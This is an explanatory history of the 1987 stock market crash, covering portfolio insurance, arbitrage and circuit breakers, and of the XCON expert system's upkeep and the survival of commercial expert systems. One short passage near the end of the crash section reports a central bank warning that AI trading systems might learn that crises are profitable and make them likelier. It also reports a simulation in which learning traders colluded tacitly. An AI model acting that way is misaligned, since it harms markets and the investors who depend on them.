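A single fund can assume that its own sales will hardly affect the price, but this assumption fails when many funds use the same formula, because each round of selling lowers prices and the formula then requires another round.

In an invented example, insured funds are together worth $60 billion, half of it in stocks, and bad news lowers stock prices by 5 percent. The formula requires the funds to sell 4 × 0.05 × $30 billion, or $6 billion. Suppose each $1 billion of sales lowers prices by another 0.5 percent in a calm market, but by 1 percent if some buyers withdraw.

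| Round | Calm market: price fall | Sales required | Buyers withdraw: price fall | Sales required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad news | 5.0% | $6.0 billion | 5.0% | $6.0 billion |
| 1 | 3.0% | $2.7 billion | 6.0% | $5.4 billion |
| 2 | 1.4% | $1.0 billion | 5.4% | $3.4 billion |
| 3 | 0.5% | $0.4 billion | 3.4% | $1.6 billion |
| Total fall, with later rounds | About 10% | | About 20% | |

The same bad news leads to a fall twice as large when buyers are scarce, although no fund has changed its rule or made a mistake in applying it.

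Leland and Rubinstein had considered what would happen if everybody wanted to use portfolio insurance. In a discussion published as Derivatives Strategy's *Portfolio Insurance Revisited* (2000), Rubinstein recalled that one of them raised the question when they first talked about the idea in 1976. They expected the market to become more volatile, which they did not think was necessarily bad, but Rubinstein did not expect a crash.

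### Futures, stocks and index arbitrage

Most portfolio insurers sold index futures rather than stocks. These are contracts whose value follows a list of stocks, and they were quicker and cheaper to trade. The main contract followed the S&P 500 index and traded at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, while the stocks traded mostly in New York.

The two prices stayed close because of index arbitrage, the other main form of program trading. An arbitrageur buys the stocks or the futures, whichever is too cheap, and sells the other at the same time. *PROTRADER* (Chen and Liang, 1989) gives an example from October 10, 1986, when the S&P 500 stood at 235.48 and a futures contract expiring in December at 236.87. The arbitrageur buys $11.77 million of the stocks and sells futures on the same amount. The two prices must meet when the contract expires, so whether the market rises or falls, the arbitrageur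 earns the difference of about $69,500 plus $123,600 in dividends, for a total of $193,100.

Chen and Liang put the return after costs at 8.21 percent a year, which looks too high. The profit before costs is 1.64 percent in ten weeks. Subtracting the 0.5 percent they allow for costs leaves about 6 percent a year, no more than Treasury bills paid in their example.

An arbitrageur has no reason to sell just because the market has fallen. But when portfolio insurers' sales pushed futures below their normal price, arbitrageurs bought the futures and sold stocks, which moved the selling from Chicago to New York.

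### Wednesday to Friday

President Reagan appointed the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, chaired by the investment banker Nicholas Brady, to investigate the crash. Its 1988 report reconstructs the week from records of individual trades.

On Wednesday, October 14, the government announced a trade deficit about $1.5 billion larger than the markets had expected, and interest rates rose. The same morning, members of a congressional committee announced a bill to end tax benefits for corporate takeovers, so investors sold shares of companies they had expected to be taken over. These two events started the decline, and portfolio insurers then sold more each day.

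| | Oct. 14 | Oct. 15 | Oct. 16 | Oct. 19 | Oct. 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the Dow, in points | −95 | −57 | −108 | −508 | +102 |
| Insurers' sales of futures | $0.5 billion | $1.0 billion | $2.1 billion | $4.0 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Insurers' share of identified futures sales, excluding market makers | 14% | 19% | 26% | 43% | 38% |

By Friday's close the market was down about 10 percent. The Task Force calculated that the insurers' models required sales of at least $12 billion by then, but insurers had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend, one adviser told a client to sell 70 percent of its remaining stocks on Monday.

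Other traders also understood the formula and could see that the insurers had sold less than it required, so they could sell first and hope to buy back at a lower price. A few mutual funds also had to sell to repay customers who were withdrawing money. On Friday alone, withdrawals from these funds exceeded their stock sales by $750 million.

### Monday's false discount

On Monday morning, so many sell orders came in that many stocks did not open for up to an hour. The published index still used Friday's prices for them, while the futures already reflected Monday's news. Futures therefore looked far too cheap, so arbitrageurs sold stocks, planning to buy futures afterward. When the stocks opened, their prices were much lower than the arbitrageurs had expected. They then hurried to buy futures, which helped start a rally that lasted about an hour.

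From 11:40 a.m. to 2 p.m., portfolio insurers sold about $1.3 billion of futures and $900 million of stocks, and the Dow fell by almost 9 percent. One institution sold stocks in 13 batches of nearly $100 million each.

These batches went through the New York Stock Exchange's Designated Order Turnaround (DOT) system, which sent orders electronically to the trading floor. Customers entered DOT orders for 396 million shares that day. At some trading posts, the mechanical order printers could not keep up. A customer who had asked to sell at the market price got whatever the price was when the order finally reached the post.

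Keith and Grody judged the exchange's systems more favorably in *Electronic Automation at the New York Stock Exchange*, where they wrote that the systems had withstood the strain "with some creaks and groans". In 1986 the exchange had planned for a capacity of 500 million shares a day, four times the volume it expected, but Monday's volume was 604 million. The two accounts are compatible if the central computers kept running while the printers fell behind. DOT had won acceptance partly because its cards looked much like the paper order tickets brokers already used, and it still depended on paper for the last step.

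The delays made arbitrage risky because nobody could tell what price a sale of stocks would bring. Many arbitrageurs stopped after about 2 p.m., which left the futures market without some of its most reliable buyers. Futures prices fell far below stock prices, which made stocks look expensive and frightened other buyers away. The Dow fell nearly 300 points in the last hour and a quarter of trading, and S&P 500 futures ended the day down 29 percent.

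### Tuesday's near breakdown

Before trading began on Tuesday, the Federal Reserve announced that it was ready to supply money to the financial system. The Dow rose almost 200 points in the first hour. But the New York exchange had barred brokerage firms from using DOT for arbitrage on their own account, so the futures again had few buyers when portfolio insurers resumed selling. The futures fell 27 percent between 10 a.m. and 12:15 p.m., to a price equivalent to a Dow of about 1,400, compared with over 2,500 six days earlier.

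The financial system was in more danger that day than on Monday. Each day, a clearinghouse collects money from investors who lost on futures and pays those who gained. Two large firms waited until after 3 p.m. for a total of $1.5 billion that the Chicago clearinghouse owed them, and false rumors spread that the clearinghouse could not pay. Some banks became reluctant to lend to firms that needed cash to settle. No clearinghouse failed, and the market recovered in the afternoon after large companies announced that they would buy back their own shares.

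### How much of the selling was insurance

The Task Force concluded that "mechanical, price-insensitive selling" by portfolio insurers and a few mutual funds had turned an ordinary decline into a crash. Rubinstein, in an article dated a week before the Task Force's report, estimated that portfolio insurance accounted for perhaps 12 percent of the dollar change in net sold positions on October 19. He doubted that this was substantial, given investors' other worries.

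The two sides used different totals. Portfolio insurers made 43 percent of Monday's identified futures sales, excluding those by market makers, who buy and sell all day. This is the better measure of the pressure on futures. The insurers' sales of futures and stocks together came to about $5.8 billion, or 14 percent of the $41 billion traded in both markets, which is the better measure of their part in the market as a whole. Neither figure measures how far prices would have fallen without the insurers' sales.

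The Chicago Mercantile Exchange appointed its own committee, which included the economists Merton Miller and Myron Scholes. Miller, Hawke and colleagues (1988) estimated in *Final Report of the Committee of Inquiry* that other investors had sold three to five times as much as the insurers. A statistical study by the exchange's staff found no reliable relation between price changes and trading by pension funds or brokerage firms over 15-minute periods. The exchange made its money from futures, so it had an interest in this result. The test would also miss the effect of traders who sold an hour early because they expected insurers to sell. Miller and colleagues acknowledged that fear of the insurers' sales may have mattered as much as the sales themselves, but said it was hard to document.

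Portfolio insurance may also have raised prices before the crash by making pension funds more willing to hold stocks. Miller and colleagues thought this effect was small. They wrote that even if funds had moved $30 billion into stocks, that was less than 5 percent of the market's $600 billion rise in 1987. This is a weak argument, because buying a few shares can raise the price of all the others. Only 3 percent of American shares changed hands during the crash, yet the market lost about $1 trillion.

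Economists still disagree about how large a fall the sales should have caused. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2013) used a general model of how trading moves prices, and it predicted a fall half as large as the actual one. A later version of the paper (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2019) reported a prediction similar to the actual fall. The estimate evidently depends a good deal on how it is calculated, but in both versions the sales explain a large part of the crash.

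### Markets without portfolio insurance

In *The International Crash of October 1987*, Roll (1988) compared 23 countries and found that stocks fell by more than 20 percent in 19 of them that month. The American decline was the fifth smallest, measured in local currencies. Countries with computer-directed trading had, if anything, smaller declines. Several Asian markets began their steepest falls before New York opened on October 19.

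This is strong evidence that a crash of this size could happen without portfolio insurance. It doesn't rule out that portfolio insurers made the American crash worse or helped start the others. Most of the foreign markets had already fallen in the second half of the previous week, when American insurers were selling, and the Task Force noted that American markets tended to lead the rest. Roll thought each country's loss could be a normal response to a worldwide movement in prices, but that leaves the cause of the movement unexplained.

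Robert Shiller, who surveyed investors right after the crash, suspected that portfolio insurance was mostly a new form of an old habit, selling when prices fell. In *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions* (1988), he reported that 10.2 percent of institutions had some policy of selling to stop losses, but only 5.5 percent used portfolio insurance. Some of the insured funds would probably have sold even without it. None of the 605 individual investors who answered, and only three of the 284 institutions, mentioned the takeover bill as important news. About a third of the individuals and half of the institutions said that in the days before the crash they had been thinking or talking about the crash of 1929. People may recall such thoughts more readily after a crash, but Shiller's evidence suggests that many investors without any formula were also ready to sell because prices were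 falling.

Six months after the crash, Leland and Rubinstein wrote in *Comments on the Market Crash* that a general panic and the trades of a few large sellers were both plausible explanations. They added that at any one time only a limited number of investors can evaluate stocks and act on what they find. These investors would have been more willing to buy if they had known that much of the selling came from a formula and not from bad news about companies. The two inventors' firm had considered publishing its planned trades in advance, and tried announcing some of them a couple of hours ahead, but found that rules prohibited it.

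Most insured funds stayed above their floors, according to Rubinstein, though many did worse than their managers had expected. By the spring of 1988 the amount of money under portfolio insurance was falling steadily. The funds had learned that they could not count on finding buyers when they all sold at once.

### Stopping the market on purpose

The Task Force recommended circuit breakers, which are planned halts in trading after a large fall. A halt gives firms time to settle their debts, and gives investors who judge a company's value time to decide whether its shares are now cheap. The Task Force acknowledged that halts trap people who want to sell. But it argued that jammed printers, unanswered telephones and improvised closures had stopped trading in October anyway, and that a planned halt would be better.

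The Chicago exchange stopped trading in S&P 500 futures at 12:15 p.m. on Tuesday, and the Dow rose 125 points in the next 45 minutes. When futures trading resumed, portfolio insurers began selling again and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. This fits the view that the halt relieved the pressure, but a halt does not change the formula, so a fund that has to sell before the halt still has to sell the same amount afterward unless prices recover. One episode on such a turbulent day is also weak evidence, particularly since companies were announcing share purchases at about the same time.

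Roll found that countries with limits on daily price changes had smaller declines in October 1987, but the difference was no longer significant once he accounted for other features of their markets.

In October 1988, American exchanges adopted rules to stop trading for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points in a day and for two hours if it fell 400. They later raised these thresholds and then replaced them with percentages. Trading first stopped under these rules in October 1997. In March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 stopped trading for 15 minutes on four days. On three of them the index closed lower than where it had stopped, though nobody can tell how far it would have fallen without the halts.

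China had a worse experience with trading halts in January 2016. Its new rules stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 percent fall. The market hit both limits on two days in the first week, and regulators then suspended the rules. Investors who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it begins. Because the two limits were so close together, the first halt probably encouraged people to sell before the second.

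Trading halts also do nothing about unpaid debts between firms, which had been the greater danger on Tuesday. In testimony to Congress in June 1988, Gould (1988) put credit, clearing and payment systems first. He argued that investors would have less reason to panic if they were confident of being paid in full and on time.

### PROTRADER, an expert system for arbitrage

Two years after the crash, Chen and Liang described PROTRADER, a prototype expert system for program trading that they built with M.1, a commercial shell. It was designed for index arbitrage, not portfolio insurance. For each index, it had only five possible actions: start buying stocks and selling futures, start the opposite trade, close out either one, or wait.

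Calculating the profit from arbitrage takes no expertise, so PROTRADER's knowledge dealt with timing. A trader who sees a profitable gap between the two prices may earn more by waiting for a wider one. Every day, experts forecast how likely the market was to rise, stay level or fall. The program combined their forecast with the typical gap in each kind of market to estimate the chance of a better opportunity. After the close, the experts described what had happened, and the program adjusted its figures.

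In one example, the experts call the market 50 percent rising and 30 percent neutral. The typical gap is 3.5 points in a rising market, 0.5 in a neutral one and −3.5 in a falling one. When a gap of 2.3 points appears, PROTRADER recommends investing half the money and keeping the rest, because a wider gap is more likely than not. This advice depends heavily on how the program treats the 20 percent the experts left unassigned. If it ignores that 20 percent, the average gap is about 2.4 points and the advice makes sense. If the experts meant that the market had a 20 percent chance of falling, the average is 1.2, and a trader should probably invest everything at once.

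Chen and Liang intended PROTRADER to carry out trades itself, but their paper describes its design and gives no trading results. October 19 would have been a hard test for such a program because that morning's gap, the largest on record, came from out-of-date stock prices. A program that relied on the published index would have sold stocks, as the human arbitrageurs did.

### AI systems that might act alike

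The funds of 1987 sold together because they used the same kind of formula. AI trading systems could also sell together, but for less visible reasons, such as several firms relying on the same underlying model or training their own models on the same data. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using AI might in future take increasingly similar positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify shocks. It also warned that a system might learn that crises are profitable and act in ways that make them more likely.

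The observed crashes involved older and simpler programs. Besides the main crash, Kyle and Obizhaeva studied two very brief crashes, in 1987 and 2010, in which prices fell further than their model predicted and soon recovered. They concluded that selling quickly makes a temporary fall worse. This would apply to any system that sells quickly, whether or not it uses AI.

The evidence on newer systems comes mostly from simulations, and it is mixed. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), the Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee placed language models in a classic trading experiment where each participant receives private information and sees what others have done. The models followed the crowd less often than people had, but they could be led to follow it when told to maximize profit. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price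 Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated traders that learned by trial and error. The traders learned, without communicating, to avoid competing hard with one another, which made prices less informative.

Neither simulation recreates the conditions of October 1987, when funds had to sell regardless of what they believed about prices. A language model that does not follow the crowd in an experiment might still sell alongside others if every firm using it set the same loss limit.

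## XCON and how many commercial expert systems survived

Firms kept most of their trading programs secret, but XCON, an expert system at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, is unusually well documented in public sources. It checked customers' computer orders, added missing parts and drew diagrams for the technicians who assembled the machines. Digital used it regularly from January 1980.

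Digital let customers choose from hundreds of components, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. An order might leave out a power supply or include parts that did not work together. Employees called technical editors looked for such problems by hand, which caused a bottleneck. Digital had tried and failed several times to write a conventional program for the job. In December 1978 John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, offered to build a prototype expert system, which he called R1. Digital later renamed it XCON.

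### How the rules assembled a computer

McDermott (1980), in *R1*, describes a version with 772 rules and a database of 420 components. It configured one model, the VAX-11/780, in six stages:

1. Check the order for mismatched or missing parts.
2. Fill the main cabinets.
3. Put circuit boards into boxes, and the boxes into expansion cabinets.
4. Add the connection panels.
5. Lay out the cabinets on the floor.
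6. Choose the cables.

The program used forward chaining. Each stage consisted of smaller subtasks, and only the rules for the current subtask could apply. Four of the rules for installing power supplies amount to this:

- **A.** If a module in a cabinet needs a power supply and none is available, add one of the right voltage to the order.
- **B.** If a power supply is available and there is space for it, install it.
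- **C.** If the module is a unibus adaptor, which connects slower devices to the computer, and no H7101 regulator is available, add one to the order.
- **D.** If the module is a unibus adaptor and both a power supply and a regulator are available, install both.

If an order includes the adaptor but neither of the other parts, rule A adds a power supply. Rules B and C then both fit, and the program applies the more specific one, C, which adds a regulator. It then applies D rather than B for the same reason, and installs the two parts together. If the program did not put more specific rules first, rule B could have installed the power supply without its regulator.

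The task suited forward chaining because nearly all the facts came with the order. XCON needed to find only one configuration that worked, whereas MYCIN had to weigh several possible causes of an infection. McDermott also found that the program rarely had to undo a decision if it made its decisions in the right sequence. For example, it chose cables last, after it had positioned everything else. People doing the same job, especially beginners, often had to go back and change something.

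The main exception was fitting boards into boxes. The program tried the best sequence of boards first, then less desirable sequences that took up less space. If none fitted, it added another box to the order.

The choice of computer was lucky. McDermott and Digital had almost started with the older PDP-11 line, which had more than ten times as many components and vaguer rules for combining them. If they had, McDermott wrote in *The Formative Years*, Digital would probably never have adopted XCON.

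### What Digital reported

In October and November 1979, six experts examined XCON's configurations for 50 recent orders. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the rest. They found 12 mistakes, 10 of them in details the human editors did not normally work out. The experts thought XCON would probably do better than people, whose attention sometimes lapsed, but the test did not measure how many mistakes people made.

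After this test, Digital expected XCON to soon configure at least 90 percent of orders correctly. Instead, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40 percent of orders between May and December 1980. The causes fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, mistakes in entering the order, and complaints about correct configurations. So roughly three-fifths of the reports, or 24 percent of orders, involved a fault in the program or its data.

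That is about the same rate as 12 mistakes in 50 orders, so XCON had probably not become worse. The experts had been impressed because most of the mistakes were minor, but a factory had to deal with each one. McDermott's explanation was that XCON had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

Staff also complained that XCON added missing parts to incomplete orders, as it was designed to do. About 20 percent of orders were incomplete. The factories could not use these configurations because they preferred to assemble what they could while they asked the customer what to do about the rest. McDermott and two Digital employees then made XCON configure such orders a second time without the additions.

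The later figures are better, but their origin is less clear. Lecture notes from Middlesex University, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, put XCON's accuracy at 95 to 98 percent, its total orders by 1986 at 80,000, and its estimated savings at $25 million a year. Teaching material from the University of Auckland reports that Digital claimed to save about $40 million a year by avoiding the cost of mistakes. Neither source explains how the savings were calculated or whether they are net of XCON's maintenance costs.

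If Digital processed the 80,000 orders at an even rate over seven years, $25 million a year works out at about $2,200 an order, which is plausible for such expensive machines. The Auckland material describes other makers' installations that waited weeks for a cable nobody had ordered. But Digital's technical editors would have caught some of these omissions without XCON, so the system's contribution depends on how many they would have missed.

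### Half the rules every year

XCON kept growing as Digital introduced new products and found new uses for the program.

| Date | Number of rules | Stage of the project |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype |
| September 1979 | 750 | Ready for the 50-order test |
| June 1980 | 500 | After the first rewrite |
| December 1980 | 850 | In use at all of Digital's US assembly plants |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | Configuring every VAX-11 made in the United States |
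| 1987 | 6,200 | Second rewrite under way |

The prototype took about three person-months and could already configure simple orders, but handling special cases required twice as many additional rules. McDermott had thought the program had about half the knowledge it needed. He found that experts often remembered a rule only when they saw XCON break it.

In 1980 four people at Carnegie Mellon spent four person-months rewriting XCON in a newer version of its programming language. They cut the number of rules by a third, partly by replacing groups of overlapping rules with general ones. McDermott expected XCON to need more than one such rewrite, because adding rules one at a time would inevitably make the program disorganized.

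XCON had taken less than one person-year to build, but Digital set up a group of 12 to look after it. Five maintained and extended the rules, three collected component data, three worked on how factories and other departments would use XCON, and one managed the group. Polit, who worked on AI at Digital, wrote in *R1 And Beyond* that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. When Digital acquired XSEL, a related program for salespeople, XCON's staff had no time to maintain it. The company eventually started training maintainers with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

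*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that about half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed every year, or about 12 rules every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change.

In 1980 McDermott thought a program of this kind was quite easy to refine and extend. The power supply rules suggest why that stopped being true. Rule D takes precedence over rule B only because it is more specific, and neither rule refers to the other. An engineer who adds a rule with an extra condition may therefore unknowingly stop an older one from applying. This is easy to check for among the eight or so rules of one subtask, but harder when thousands of rules pass results to one another. Ripple-down rules, the method behind the Sydney laboratory program PEIRS, reduced this danger by attaching each correction to the rule it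 corrected.

Digital responded with a new language, RIME, designed to make rules easier to maintain, and began rewriting XCON in it. Soloway and colleagues assessed RIME's potential during the rewrite, so they could not show whether maintenance became cheaper over the following years. In *Configuration Expert Systems*, Neumann studied XCON and three similar programs and concluded that configuration needed a design very different from plain rules.

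### A third still thriving after five years

XCON had a large staff and a company that depended on it. *Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995) traced what happened to less famous systems through a telephone survey covering an important subset of the commercial applications in a catalog compiled in 1987. By 1992 most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, while about a third continued to thrive.

If the losses were steady, about one system in five disappeared each year. Gill's figure has no comparison with conventional programs of the same age, so it is unclear whether this was a bad record for business software of the time. Systems that someone considered worth publicizing were probably more likely to be in the catalog than prototypes that never worked, so the survival rate for all the expert systems that companies started was presumably lower.

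Gill found that the systems had mostly not failed on technical performance or cost. The four reasons he emphasized were all managerial:

- users did not accept the system
- the company could not keep its developers
- the change from development to maintenance went badly
- the company's priorities shifted.

However, the second and third reasons are partly technical. Losing a developer is much more serious if nobody else can understand the rules. Digital could afford to train replacements for a year, but a small department with one expert system could not.

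Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2002), in *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years*, give more detail on eight systems begun at the Finnish company Nokia between 1986 and 1990. They had helped develop the systems and chose the most influential and widely used ones, so the sample was limited to successes. Some fell out of use for reasons unrelated to the software. DXCON, which configured telephone exchanges roughly as XCON configured computers, was used for several hundred deliveries before Nokia stopped using it around 1997 as its fixed-line exchange business declined.

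Other systems had the difficulties that Gill's summary understates. RFT was supposed to capture experienced engineers' rules for designing radio circuits. A prototype was fairly easy to build, but the rules were extremely hard to keep up to date, and only the graphical interface survived. CabCon, which designed cables, could not produce enough different structures, and its users found its designs awkward to correct by hand. It remained in mostly experimental use until 1996. MATIAS used a few thousand rules to advise a bank on farm loans. Although most of the knowledge was already in written regulations, its builders had trouble checking and maintaining so many rules.

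In several of these projects, people wanted more control than the program gave them. Users of Nokia's project planner, for example, mostly ignored its automatic scheduling and moved tasks around themselves. The design was part of the cause, though a manager might record this as poor user acceptance.

### A small market that changed hands

In 1987, at the height of the boom, Butler Cox titled the first chapter of its report "Expert systems: an opportunity for business now". Gill recalls a forecast that the market would reach $4 billion, about ten times its actual size.

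*Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), from a Cutter Information Corp. trade newsletter, estimated that American sellers of expert system tools earned $87.8 million in 1988 and $104.7 million in 1989, including consulting. The newsletter called its method "less than scientific" and expressed doubt that any specific number was correct. For one class of tools, the 1989 figures in its text and table differ by $6.5 million. Estimates by a rival firm, Ovum, were about twice as high. The newsletter's totals excluded computers and what customers spent on building their own systems.

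Rough figures show that the market had not collapsed by 1989, but different firms were succeeding. Several vendors had gone out of business in 1987 and 1988, and the makers of Lisp workstations were in decline. Most companies wanted expert systems on the mainframes that already held their data, not on separate machines that only specialists could program. Sales of mainframe tools rose from $11 million to $22 million in a year. American Express had also moved its card program to a mainframe after the pilot, and the program outlasted most of the firms that had sold Lisp machines.

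The newsletter announced in 1990 that "the AI winter is over" and expected some prosperous years for the remaining vendors. It also predicted that the term "knowledge-based systems" would replace "expert systems". Software Memories reports that IntelliCorp, which sold the leading Lisp-based tool, later moved to object-oriented programming, a general way of organizing software.

The rules outlasted many of the companies that sold the tools, but it is hard to tell how widely they stayed in use. The newsletter counted several hundred medium and large systems and several thousand small ones in use, often for routine tasks such as finding faults in equipment. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 in use. That count could be too high or too low, because a published record may outlast the system it describes and many companies never wrote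 about theirs. *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, a survey of British organizations, found very little use, much of it routine. But managers answering a survey might not have counted an ordinary loan or ordering program as an expert system, even if it had rules built into it.

### Whether language models make rules cheaper

A language model can turn instructions in ordinary English into working code, so it should reduce some of the work that Digital had to do. New maintainers would need less training in an unfamiliar programming language. Collecting the data on XCON's 420 components took about three person-months, partly because much of it was not in machine-readable form. A language model could now extract much of that data from manuals.

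The savings could be large even if a person read every change. Suppose a model drafted all 3,100 of XCON's yearly rule changes and got 2 percent, or 62, wrong. At ten minutes each, an engineer could read all the changes in about 517 hours, less than a third of a working year. Digital had five people maintaining and extending XCON's rules when there were only 850.

An engineer reading rules one at a time would not see that a new rule had displaced an old one. The engineer would also have to rerun past orders, and when a product changes, the right answers to those orders may change too. Someone has to work out the new answers, which is slow. In 1979, XCON's experts needed about an hour to check each order.

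A model also cannot copy knowledge that nobody has written down, such as the special cases that XCON's experts remembered only when they saw a mistake. It might help the experts find these cases sooner by inventing unusual orders for them to review. A program like MATIAS would be an easier place to start because its loan regulations were written down, but vague wording would still be a problem. O'Leary and Kingston, in *Artificial Intelligence in Business II*, describe tests in which students and business consultants gave an expert system opposite answers about the same situation because they understood its terms differently. Even a fluent draft of a rule would have the same problem if it kept a word like "recently".

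In recent medical systems that combine rules with language models, people still have to maintain the rules. The language models mostly do other work, such as talking to patients in UpDoc's product or drafting a plan in the dementia example from Kang and colleagues.

In 2025, the DXplain team proposed using a language model to help find errors in its disease profiles. This comes closer to the problem of upkeep, but the team's tests dealt with data entry and diagnosis. To measure how much upkeep work a language model saves, a company could give the same year of product changes to two teams, only one of which uses the model, and compare their hours and the faulty orders that followed.
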